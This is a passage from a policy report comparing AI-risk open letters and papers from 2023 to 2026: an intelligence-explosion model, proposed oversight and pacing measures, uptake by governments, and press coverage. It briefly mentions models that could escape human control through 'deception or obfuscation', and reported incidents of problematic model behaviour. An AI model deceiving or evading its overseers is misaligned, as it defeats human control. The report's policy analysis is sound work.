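The result is very sensitive to r. With the same β, the tenfold speed-up arrives after more than two and a half years if r is 1.2, the bottom of the range of central estimates, and after about nine months if r is 1.9. A government would probably treat nine months' warning quite differently from 31 months', and the evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

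The example also comes close to the point where the equation stops making sense. If the doublings kept shortening at the same rate forever, they would all be over in less than 19 months, and the software would then be infinitely good. The authors said that this is impossible, because people or machines must solve some problems in sequence and chips can only run so fast, and that r must eventually fall below 1. The tenfold speed-up arrives only about seven weeks before the equation reaches infinity, so it is hard to know how much of the last few doublings to believe.

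The example is cautious in one respect, because it begins at today's pace even though the authors expected full automation to add the equivalent of millions of researchers, which could make progress jump at the start.

### Doubts the authors stated

Chan and colleagues described four kinds of friction that could prevent or slow an explosion: ideas get harder to find (which r already measures), computing power is limited, some tasks are hard to automate, and new models take time to train. They also discussed the weaknesses of their own numbers in the supplement.

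Computing power is probably the most serious of the three. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for access. The worked example does not account for this. The authors answered that researchers might learn more from small experiments, make experiments more efficient, or use approaches that need less computing. Nobody has shown that these would be enough.

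Two of the authors had worked out part of the answer on hard-to-automate tasks in another paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In their model, automation can offset diminishing returns because research in one sector makes other sectors more productive and because higher output pays for more research.

The estimates of r come from years when companies were also buying far more chips, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when computing power is high than when it is low. If the number of chips stopped growing, r would be lower than the past suggests. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields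 whose work helped.

Most estimates, however, leave out improvements made after a model's initial training or in the tools around it, and counting them would raise r. One brilliant researcher may also achieve what any number of mediocre ones can't, in which case more capable systems would help more than the equation assumes.

The authors admitted that they don't know exactly what A should measure. How efficiently a model runs determines how many copies a company can afford, but existing estimates of r use training efficiency. Nobody knows whether the two behave alike, which the authors called frustrating.

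Ho and Whitfill, whose data Chan and colleagues used, had already made the main criticism of the data in 2025. They blamed experts' disagreement about a software explosion on a lack of strong evidence, and said that existing work had relied on flawed data and models. As their title suggests, they thought the debate needed experiments. The September paper repeats many of these criticisms, then argues that the stakes justify preparing anyway. That argument is reasonable for measures that impose little burden, such as reporting, but less persuasive for a limit on how quickly capabilities may grow, which would be a heavy burden if r turned out to be below 1.

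### Three groups of recommendations

The first group of proposals is about visibility. Companies would report how much of their research is automated, how fast their systems are improving, how they divide their research spending and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions. Governments could also station outside auditors at companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. Companies would face stricter duties if their systems are at the frontier of AI research or pass a threshold that policymakers would still have to choose.

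The second group covers steering and constraining an explosion. Its measures include

- safety requirements that a company must meet before it continues development, perhaps with a limit on how much capabilities can grow in a given time;
- tools for verifying future agreements to pace progress, whether within a country or between countries;
- closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, with a way to halt particular workloads;
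- isolated networks for some tests and deployments;
- support for safety research and for beneficial uses that the market neglects, such as finding treatments for neglected diseases;
- war games, and clear statements of how a country would deter another from scaling up automated research.

The third group is about adapting. Governments would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control. They would make sure their own use of AI is legal, give citizens and legislators AI tools to detect abuses, and pay for medical defences against biological attacks. Chan and colleagues thought many of these safeguards take years to set up and would come too late if governments waited for the explosion.

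They warned that the powers they proposed could do harm. For example, a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow down every company except one it favoured. They asked policymakers to weigh such abuse and delayed benefits against the risk of doing nothing.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field 2026) reports interviews with 25 other specialists, who were split on whether regulators should set red lines but almost all favoured transparency measures. Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use, out of public view. If they are right, rules that apply only when a company releases a product would miss the systems that matter most. The first group of proposals in the 22-author paper therefore has both the best argument and the widest support, while a government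 should expect strong opposition to the constraints in the second.

### The two side by side

| | *Pacing the Frontier* | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing | Three groups of measures, mostly for governments to consider |
| Reasons | A short warning about loss of control and competitive pressure | A model of the feedback loop, with data, a worked example and references |
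| Disclosed uncertainty | One clause saying the speed-up is hard to predict | Ranges for r, four frictions and a list of likely errors |
| Conflicts of interest | Every signatory works for an AI company, as the heading makes clear | A few authors work for AI companies; others have built their careers on the subject |
| What a critic can dispute | The motives, the timing and the meaning of "pace" | Any number, assumption or measure, one at a time |

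The letter's only request appears in the paper as one item, on verifying agreements, in the second group of proposals. A reader who accepts the letter has therefore agreed to perhaps a twentieth of what the paper proposes. The paper's wider range makes it less emphatic. Dan Hendrycks had worried in 2023 that a long menu of interventions would dilute a warning. Most of the paper's proposals are also listed as things policymakers "should consider", which makes it hard to say that a government has rejected any of them. It is easier to tell whether a government supports the letter, which has only one request.

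The paper disclosed more uncertainty than the letter, which affected the kind of criticism each received. Catalini and Sinofsky had no numbers to attack in the letter, so they attacked its likely consequences and the people behind it. Someone who doubts the paper can argue that r is below 1 or that chips will run out, and its authors have to answer with evidence. They are also harder to accuse of exaggerating, because they published the figures that weaken their case.

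The paper's evidence that automation is under way still comes largely from Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders can't check it. Both companies benefit if customers and investors believe that their systems are that capable, and an Anthropic co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist are among the authors. The paper recommends reporting and outside auditors, which would fix this problem, and a company that was inflating its figures would have little reason to want auditors. Part of the theory also comes from the authors' own earlier work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Tom Davidson, had already argued that the feedback loop was probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. That gives the two a reputation to defend, though readers can check their reasoning.

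The authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. The signature of OpenAI's chief scientist therefore does not bind the company to the paper's proposals for embedded auditors or limits on capability growth. OpenAI did officially endorse the letter, which commits it to much less.

### Who put their name to both

At least three people did:

- **Jakub Pachocki**, chief scientist of OpenAI;
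- **Jack Clark**, a co-founder of Anthropic;
- **Dawn Song**, a computer scientist at Berkeley and vice president of AI research at Meta.

Most of the paper's authors could not have signed the letter because they did not work for an AI company. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and Andrew Barto, who signed the 2023 pause letter but opposed strong regulation of research. Seven of the 22, including Song, had co-written the *Science* paper on extreme AI risks. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had co-written the 2023 paper on regulating frontier models.

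Dawn Song signed the letter as a Meta vice president. Her signature was newsworthy because her chief executive attacked the letter's message the same day. When the paper came out, Stan introduced her as being from UC Berkeley and cited The Wall Street Journal for her job at Meta. Both descriptions are true, but a reader who saw only her Berkeley affiliation would have missed a possible conflict of interest.

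Pachocki also wrote a blog post between the two, *An Alien Mind*, saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That claim is stronger than anything in the letter, and it covers his own employer. He could not have expected a thousand colleagues at rival companies to all sign it.

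## What governments and legislators took up

Most of these appeals were written to get governments to act. This section grades uptake by strict rules to show how far governments did so. A speech that repeats an appeal's words counts as quotation, even if the speaker's office publishes the text. A policy that only resembles the request counts as possible adoption, because officials may have got the idea elsewhere.

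| Appeal | Clearest official use | Grade | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | EU legislators replied to it and US senators asked witnesses about it | Mention | Hardly any of these officials wanted a pause |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | The president of the European Commission and the British prime minister quoted it in full | Quotation | It made no specific request that anyone could adopt |
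| Paper on frontier AI regulation, July 2023 | A US executive order used a threshold and a phrase found in the paper | Possible adoption, uncredited | OpenAI had already suggested similar rules to senators |
| Paper on managing AI risks, October 2023 | Its lead author helped to write an EU code with similar measures | Possible adoption | Companies had begun to adopt some of the measures themselves |
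| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | A California law protects some staff who report dangers | Possible adoption, in part | An earlier bill already had such protections |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A White House adviser attacked it, and a bill in Congress would ban superintelligence | Mention; possible adoption if the bill passes | The bill also contains measures that the statement did not request |

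The table leaves out the staff letter, the 22-author paper and the scientists' letter on cybersecurity because they were published between July and October 2026, too recently to compare with the others. A prime minister can repeat a statement the day after it appears, but reports and laws often take a year or more.

### Replies to the pause letter

UNESCO responded on 30 March 2023, the day after the letter made the news, by calling on countries to implement its recommendation on AI ethics immediately, according to Fox News. UNESCO said the recommendation, which its member states had endorsed in November 2021, provided all the necessary safeguards. If that was true, the laboratories did not need to stop work while experts wrote new ones.

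Twelve Members of the European Parliament replied to the letter in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). All twelve were working on the EU's AI Act, and they came from parties ranging from the Greens to the nationalist right. They wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They said they agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that AI needed "significant political attention", but they did not ask for a pause, which was the letter's central request.

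The legislators promised rules for foundation models within the AI Act and wanted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit. The Inquirer's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) reported the call for a summit. The final AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, and governments held a summit that November, convened by Britain rather than by von der Leyen and Biden.

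The pause letter deserves little credit for the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI. EU governments had already included such rules in their draft in December 2022, before GPT-4 came out. The legislators wrote that recent advances in AI, and the public's access to it, had made them reconsider their work. The letter may have made it easier for them to say so publicly.

US senators discussed the letter at a hearing on 16 May 2023 (the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024)). Near the end of the nearly three-hour hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the signatories had been right to call for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". Gary Marcus, who had signed, corrected him, saying that the letter covered only systems like a future GPT-5 and that about 27,000 people had signed it, not about 1,000 as Hawley had said.

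Hawley then asked Marcus whether he endorsed the moratorium. Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He preferred a pause on deployment, meaning the release of systems to something like 100 million people without outside review. Sam Altman thought "the frame of the letter is wrong", because a model should have to pass audits and safety tests regardless of how much time had passed. He asked what the companies were supposed to do when the six months ended.

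Altman also told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. If so, OpenAI was temporarily doing roughly what the letter called for, but without the public and verifiable commitment the drafters wanted, and the senators did not ask him for one. Christina Montgomery of IBM was not sure a pause was practical. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, warned that "the world won't wait", and Senator Cory Booker said there would be no pause because nobody could enforce one. Marcus agreed with Booker and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems and to shift effort towards trustworthy AI.

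Blumenthal and Booker therefore publicly rejected the letter's request for a moratorium, and a signatory agreed with them. Some of the letter's other proposals did much better that day. Senators and witnesses talked at length about outside audits, labels for AI-generated content, a new agency and liability for harm. Hawley went straight from discussing the moratorium to discussing a law that would let people sue AI companies. But none of these ideas was unique to the letter. Blumenthal's additions to the printed record include a three-page memorandum from the Future of Life Institute and a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

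### The sentence that leaders quoted

At a Senate hearing two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Senator Blumenthal read Altman a line that Altman had once written, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Even a senator who had prepared for the hearing could take a warning about human extinction as a warning about unemployment. The Center's statement is much harder to misread in this way because it names extinction and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

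Leaders began repeating the sentence almost at once. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it on Twitter, saying his government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). On 12 June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world should take them seriously. His paraphrase was stronger than the original, which only puts AI "alongside" nuclear war.

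In September, von der Leyen (2023) quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament. She then called on Parliament to pass the AI Act quickly and proposed a global body to study AI's risks and benefits, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. She also said Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups.

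None of these proposals came from the statement. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and France and Canada had suggested a panel modelled on the IPCC in 2018. The supercomputers would help companies build AI, which fits oddly with the warning about extinction a few minutes earlier. Von der Leyen used the statement to show that her existing programme was urgent, which was easy to do because the statement proposed no remedy.

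Rishi Sunak quoted the *Statement on AI Risk* in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before his AI summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology, then warned that terrorists could misuse AI and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it. He quoted the statement to support this last point. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) put the comparison with pandemics in its headline and attributed it to Sunak rather than to the signatories.

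In the same speech Sunak explained why he would not legislate yet, asking how anyone could write laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. Computer Weekly reported that he also pointed to £100 million his government had already invested in a taskforce, which it had announced in April 2023, a month before the statement. The institute was new, and a signatory could reasonably see it as giving the risk priority, but a government that only wanted to know what new models could do might have set up the same institute.

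The statement coincided with a change in the British government's approach to AI. In its white paper of 29 March 2023, the government had promised a "pro-innovation" approach. On the day after the statement, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government as "keenly light touch". Within weeks the law firm Ropes & Gray wrote that Sunak was said to be increasingly worried and apparently leaning towards revising the white paper's plans. On 7 June he announced the summit.

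But Sunak had heard about the danger before he read the statement. On 24 May, six days before its publication, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom signed it. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint account of the meeting, lists existential threats among the risks they discussed, but not who raised them. The statement, the meeting or his own advisers may have persuaded Sunak, and the dates fit all three explanations.

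British MPs also took up the subject. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) went to print seven weeks after the statement and came out at the end of August. It identified twelve challenges for policymakers, the last of which was the "existential challenge", with the wording "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life", according to Digital Health's *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report*. The committee treated the risk of extinction as a view that some people hold and that governments should prepare for if it could be right. This is far from calling it a global priority, but its inclusion suggests that the MPs did not consider it absurd.

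### Rules that resemble the two papers

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had the same reporting threshold, 10^26 operations, as the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The order's definition of a dangerous model also includes one that could escape human control by "deception or obfuscation", and the paper lists "deception and obfuscation" as a dangerous ability in the same context. Many people could have chosen the same round number independently, but the phrase is more unusual, so it is better evidence that somebody involved in the order knew the paper or its authors.

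This still does not prove that the order drew on the paper, whose ideas were circulating in Washington before it was published. At the May hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a law should define the systems it covered. Altman said the easiest way was a threshold of computing power, which officials would have to change as algorithms became more efficient, but he preferred thresholds based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He also proposed licences. The July paper contains all of these ideas, and several of its authors worked at or with OpenAI. Officials could have taken the order's computing threshold from the paper, from Altman's testimony, or from a conversation with him or one of the paper's authors.

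The order adopted reporting, which the paper recommended as a first step, but it did not create a licence for frontier models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold as the order, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

In September 2023, two months after the paper appeared, the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it then built the summit around "frontier AI". Ministers could have taken the word from the paper or from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had also named in July. For the summit, the government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, whereas the paper's definition depended on how dangerous a model could be.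 The government's definition let officials invite companies to the summit without first deciding that their products were dangerous.

The paper's main recommendations had less influence in London than its terminology. The paper had called for government intervention, but Sunak chose testing and voluntary cooperation.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published both versions of their paper just before AI summits. On the eve of the Seoul summit, the University of Oxford presented the second version as a warning that governments had not done enough in the previous six months. Co-author Philip Torr said that leaders should move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

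The next day, 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks defining which risks were intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that limit. These promises closely resemble the paper's "if-then commitments". But governments and companies settle such texts before a summit opens, so an article published the day before can hardly have changed this one. The October 2023 version could have, although Anthropic had published a policy of this kind a month earlier. Publishing just before a summit is a good way to reach journalists but leaves very little time to influence the negotiators.

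Some of the authors influenced policy more directly in Brussels, by helping to write the rules. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was published in July 2025. Bengio chaired one of the working groups, and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the July 2023 paper, was vice-chair of another. The code commits the makers of the most advanced models to assess risks such as loss of control, bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents. Both papers had recommended similar measures. The papers may also have helped the Commission decide whom to appoint.

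### The letter about the right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 people who had worked at leading AI companies published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had links to Google DeepMind. Six signatories, including all the current OpenAI staff, withheld their names. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, but the signatories had a personal stake in what it requested.

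The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect employees who report illegal acts, while many AI risks come from conduct that is still legal. An employee who thinks a model could help terrorists may have no illegal act to report. The letter also objected to agreements that stopped former employees from criticising a company. OpenAI had required some departing staff to sign such agreements or risk losing their shares, and had promised to stop only days before the letter appeared, after journalists exposed the practice.

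The letter is short, but its requests are as exact as those in many policy papers. Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders' latest open letter is a warning against AI* quoted Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who had criticised the pause letter. She said she had declined to sign several letters she agreed with because she was tired of them and they were blurring together, but she found this one less vague than most. She explained that a large group's language becomes vague because everyone has to be willing to sign it. That problem was much smaller with only 13 signatories.

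Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) predicted that the 13 signatories' letter would probably be as ineffective as the pause letter. It mentioned an exception, the letter in which almost all of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return after the board dismissed him in November 2023. He was back within days, because the employees had threatened to leave and the company could not run without them. The 13 signatories had no such leverage, and several had already left.

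Not all the companies accepted the four requests, but legislators took up the subject. That September, William Saunders, one of the signatories, testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Mitchell. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Its whistleblower provisions cover part of what the signatories had asked the companies to do.

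| Request in the 2024 letter | Provision in the California law |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid staff to criticise the company over risks, and no loss of shares for doing so | Companies may not use contracts or policies to stop certain staff reporting serious dangers to the authorities. There is no general right to criticise |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with directors every quarter |
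| A culture in which staff can raise concerns openly, including with the public | No equivalent |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information after other routes have failed | Protection for reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain managers, but not to the public |

The law best meets the signatories' concerns by protecting reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. Its worst gap is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. It also does little for former employees, who made up most of the signatories.

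It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. That bill already included protections for employees when the state senate passed it, two weeks before the letter came out. Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener then introduced SB 53 with whistleblower protection as one of its two main parts and added the transparency rules later. In June 2025 an expert group that Newsom had convened also recommended protecting whistleblowers.

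So the idea did not come from the letter, but its signatories kept working on it. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, publicly attacked OpenAI in August 2024 for opposing SB 1047. They were also examples of the problem, which is useful to a legislator defending a provision against lobbyists. The letter probably helped whistleblower protection survive when other parts of the vetoed bill did not. There is a better case that it influenced a law than that the pause letter did, though the pause letter had thousands of times as many signatories.

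### Official reactions in 2025 and 2026

The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the *Statement on Superintelligence* within days. Eleven months later, in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. The ban resembles what the 2025 statement requested, and the pause resembles the government moratorium that the 2023 letter called for if the laboratories would not stop. Gary Marcus had recommended a Cabinet-level agency to the Senate in 2023.

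The bill's resemblance to the statement is weak evidence of influence, because by 2026 many people were demanding a ban on superintelligence. The bill also goes further than the statement, since it would pause development short of superintelligence. If Congress passed it, the statement's signatories would get most of what they asked for, but that would not show that the sponsors got the idea from them.

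In late 2026, some legislators also relied on warnings from individual scientists and insiders, including some who had signed the open letters. Common Dreams reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had posted a warning that superintelligence was arriving and people could lose control of it. He was apparently reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with an AI's help. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn Congress. She wanted an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction.

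The staff letter had asked Washington to back an international project. Two months later, the White House reached a voluntary accord with six companies, which did not meet that request because it was between one government and firms. In October, scientists argued against the accord in a letter on cybersecurity, so in that case the officials influenced the letter.

The 22 authors published their paper on 28 September, the same month as the Sanders–Casar bill, so the bill's sponsors are very unlikely to have taken their proposed pause from the published paper. The October letter came after both.

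### Private meetings, summits and accidents

Signatories and authors often had other ways to reach the same officials. Altman and other chief executives visited the White House in early May 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The evening before the Senate hearing, Altman had dinner with dozens of members of Congress, several of whom told reporters they were impressed. He was about to tour capitals on six continents to talk to policymakers (PBS). At the hearing, Blumenthal thanked the witnesses for meeting the senators privately, and Booker described an earlier conversation with Altman as compelling.

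This access makes it hard to judge the extinction statement's influence, because the people with the best access also signed it. If a leader quotes the statement after meeting three of its signatories, the meeting may have persuaded the leader and the statement may only have supplied a convenient sentence. Academics had less access in early 2023, but that changed quickly. According to Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Bengio and Russell testified in July beside Dario Amodei. Signing two famous appeals may have helped them get invited, though Bengio's Turing Award and the standard textbook Russell co-wrote would have made them obvious choices anyway.

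It is hard to judge how much open letters influence summits, because officials preparing a summit need a vocabulary, a list of risks and something to announce whether or not anyone has written a letter. At the 2023 British summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU issued a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not contain the word "extinction", although the host, Rishi Sunak, had quoted the Statement on AI Risk a week earlier. Negotiators had to find wording that all the governments could accept, much as the statement had needed wording that both Sam Altman and his critics would sign.

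Accidents can also lead governments to act where an appeal has failed. The US government restricted several models in mid-2026 in response to fears of cyberattacks. If the break-ins at other organisations that year lead to rules on isolating models, the scientists who asked for those rules in October will have been right about the remedy, but it will be hard to tell whether governments would have made the rules without their letter.

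The best evidence of influence would be dated drafts that show when a threshold or phrase entered a text, notes of who attended which meeting, and interviews with the officials who wrote the text. For Executive Order 14110, a draft from before July 2023 that already contained "deception or obfuscation" would rule out the published paper as the source of the phrase, while a first appearance in August would make the paper a likely source. Historians may eventually see such drafts, because US law opens most presidential records to the public some years after a president leaves office.

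## What journalists reported and what readers took from it

Most people who know about these appeals probably learned of them from the news and never opened the documents. There seems to be no published count of the news stories about each letter or paper, but researchers have counted AI news in general, and a small sample of reports shows how journalists covered particular documents.

### How much AI news was about extinction

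For *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) collected 1,682 headlines about AI that ten American and European newspapers published between June 2022 and May 2023. The monthly number rose from 44 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 446 in May. It had grown every month before the pause letter appeared at the end of March, so the letter came during a boom that ChatGPT had started.

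They also scored the headlines for "AI anxiety". A headline scored higher if, for example, it presented AI as the one acting, used the future tense or mentioned a danger such as machines escaping control. After ChatGPT's launch, the average score rose 61% in the five regional newspapers and fell 7% in the five national ones. In both groups it began to fall in March, so there is no sign that the pause letter made headlines more alarming. The sample ends the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, too early to show the statement's effect.

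Existential risk was a minor subject even in news about AI's dangers. According to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential risks appeared in 6.7% of the North American coverage sampled and 9% of the European coverage, while harms to society appeared in about half of the North American sample. These percentages don't measure prominence, since a front-page story may count the same as a short item.

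Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, analysed 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023. Coverage jumped around major AI developments and policy discussions, and articles on regulation and security had a more negative tone than those on business. But about an eighth of the sample came from two services that distribute press releases. The researchers also kept only articles that named a language model and its maker, so they would have missed a report on an open letter if the report mentioned no chatbot.

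Companies were supplying much of the news about AI long before these letters. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises a 2018 study of British media, which found that nearly 60% of AI articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Journalists who already covered AI through its companies had an obvious reason to report a warning signed by the heads of three of them.

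### What the headlines on the letters left out

This small sample consists of five news reports on the extinction statement: Roose's in the New York Times; Verma's *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts* (2023) in the Washington Post; Cohen's *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* (2023) for Fox News; one in the Los Angeles Times; and one that a news aggregator reposted, AllSides' *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023). All five headlines contain the word "extinction" and credit the warning to experts or industry leaders. None mentions the signatories' request to make the risk a global priority.

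Many readers still saw the whole sentence, because The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and AllSides all printed it near the top of their articles. A letter of several paragraphs would be too long for that.

The Center for AI Safety had headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn" and named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first. Roose wrote instead that "industry leaders" had issued the warning, and named Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei first. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) also led with Altman, and went through who had and hadn't signed. This coverage presented the scientists' warning as one from businessmen about their own product, which made it natural to ask what they stood to gain. The next day, Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted critics such as the retired nuclear scientist Cheryl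 Rofer, who called the claim "BS" and said the real risks were global warming and nuclear weapons.

The statement contained no argument, so reporters had to look for one elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times took examples from the center's list of eight kinds of risk, including AI-designed chemical weapons and people becoming completely dependent on machines. In the New York Times, Roose included OpenAI's recent proposals, so readers got the center's warning together with the company's remedies.

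The pause letter gave journalists more to explain. Fortune's launch-day headline began with Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the number of signatories, but broadcasters also interviewed signatories and other researchers. CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* lists interviews that researchers at the Cambridge institute gave to the BBC, the Irish Times and others, including one in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed why he had signed.

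In their letter of July 2026, staff asked for tools that would make a slower pace possible. Gold's report for CNN had a headline about employees "calling for a slowdown". Gold wrote in the first sentence that they had urged the US government to slow AI development, and gave the actual request in the second paragraph. Other outlets were more careful: The Next Web's headline was about "a way to slow AI", and The Indian Express wrote of "mechanisms to pace AI". CNN's reading was understandable, because Altman had said in a podcast that same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But anyone who read only CNN's headline would have thought over a thousand AI workers wanted to slow down now.

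### Whether the press ignores papers

Coalition papers are longer and harder to summarise than open letters, but journalists still covered the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion that Alan Chan wrote with 21 others. Outlets in at least four countries reported it: Axios in the United States, The Guardian in Britain, Exame in Brazil and HotNews in Romania.

The reports began with names, as reports on the letters had. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) opened with "some of the world's foremost" researchers and their employers. HotNews, relaying The Guardian's story, put the "godfathers of AI" in its headline, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, and noted that Yann LeCun, the third of them, had not taken part.

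Both reports covered much more of the paper than their openings suggested. Olson wrote that an explosion was far from certain and listed all four frictions that might prevent one. He also reported the paper's calls for government visibility, ways to slow automated research and preparation for its effects. HotNews gave more detail, including a definition, three kinds of risk and five specific measures, such as limiting how much an AI may improve in a given period. Both left out the mathematics, including the estimated returns to research effort, so readers learned that the explosion was uncertain but not that the paper's ranges included values too low to produce one. Olson wrote that a year's advances could take weeks, but did not mention that the worked example needed 17 months to reach that speed.

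The October 2023 paper on managing AI risks, which Hinton and Bengio also co-wrote, was covered similarly. A Reuters headline reported one of its recommendations, that governments and firms should spend more on AI safety. So famous names seem to matter more than format in getting a document reported, but format affects what the story can contain. A paper gives journalists specific measures to describe, while the one-sentence statement left them to write mostly about who signed it.

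This comparison is weak because no equally good paper by unknown authors came out in the same week. The timing also helped in 2026, because Axios had just revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who criticize claims about existential risk in *AI going rogue?*, also think that well-known scientists give such claims legitimacy and media attention, though they don't measure this effect. Journalists quoted in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* offered another explanation, that AI seems more powerful than earlier technologies such as Facebook. That would attract coverage whoever had signed.

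### Whether talk of extinction distracts readers

Critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement often said that they drew attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

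The table shows how reading about existential risk changed average ratings. "Uncertain" marks changes that were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

| Rating | Study 1, February 2024 | Study 2, May 2024 | Study 3, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
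| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, uncertain |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics, and it did not recur in the larger June study. In every group, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The effect on existential concern was modest, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and it became uncertain when the researchers used a ten-point scale.

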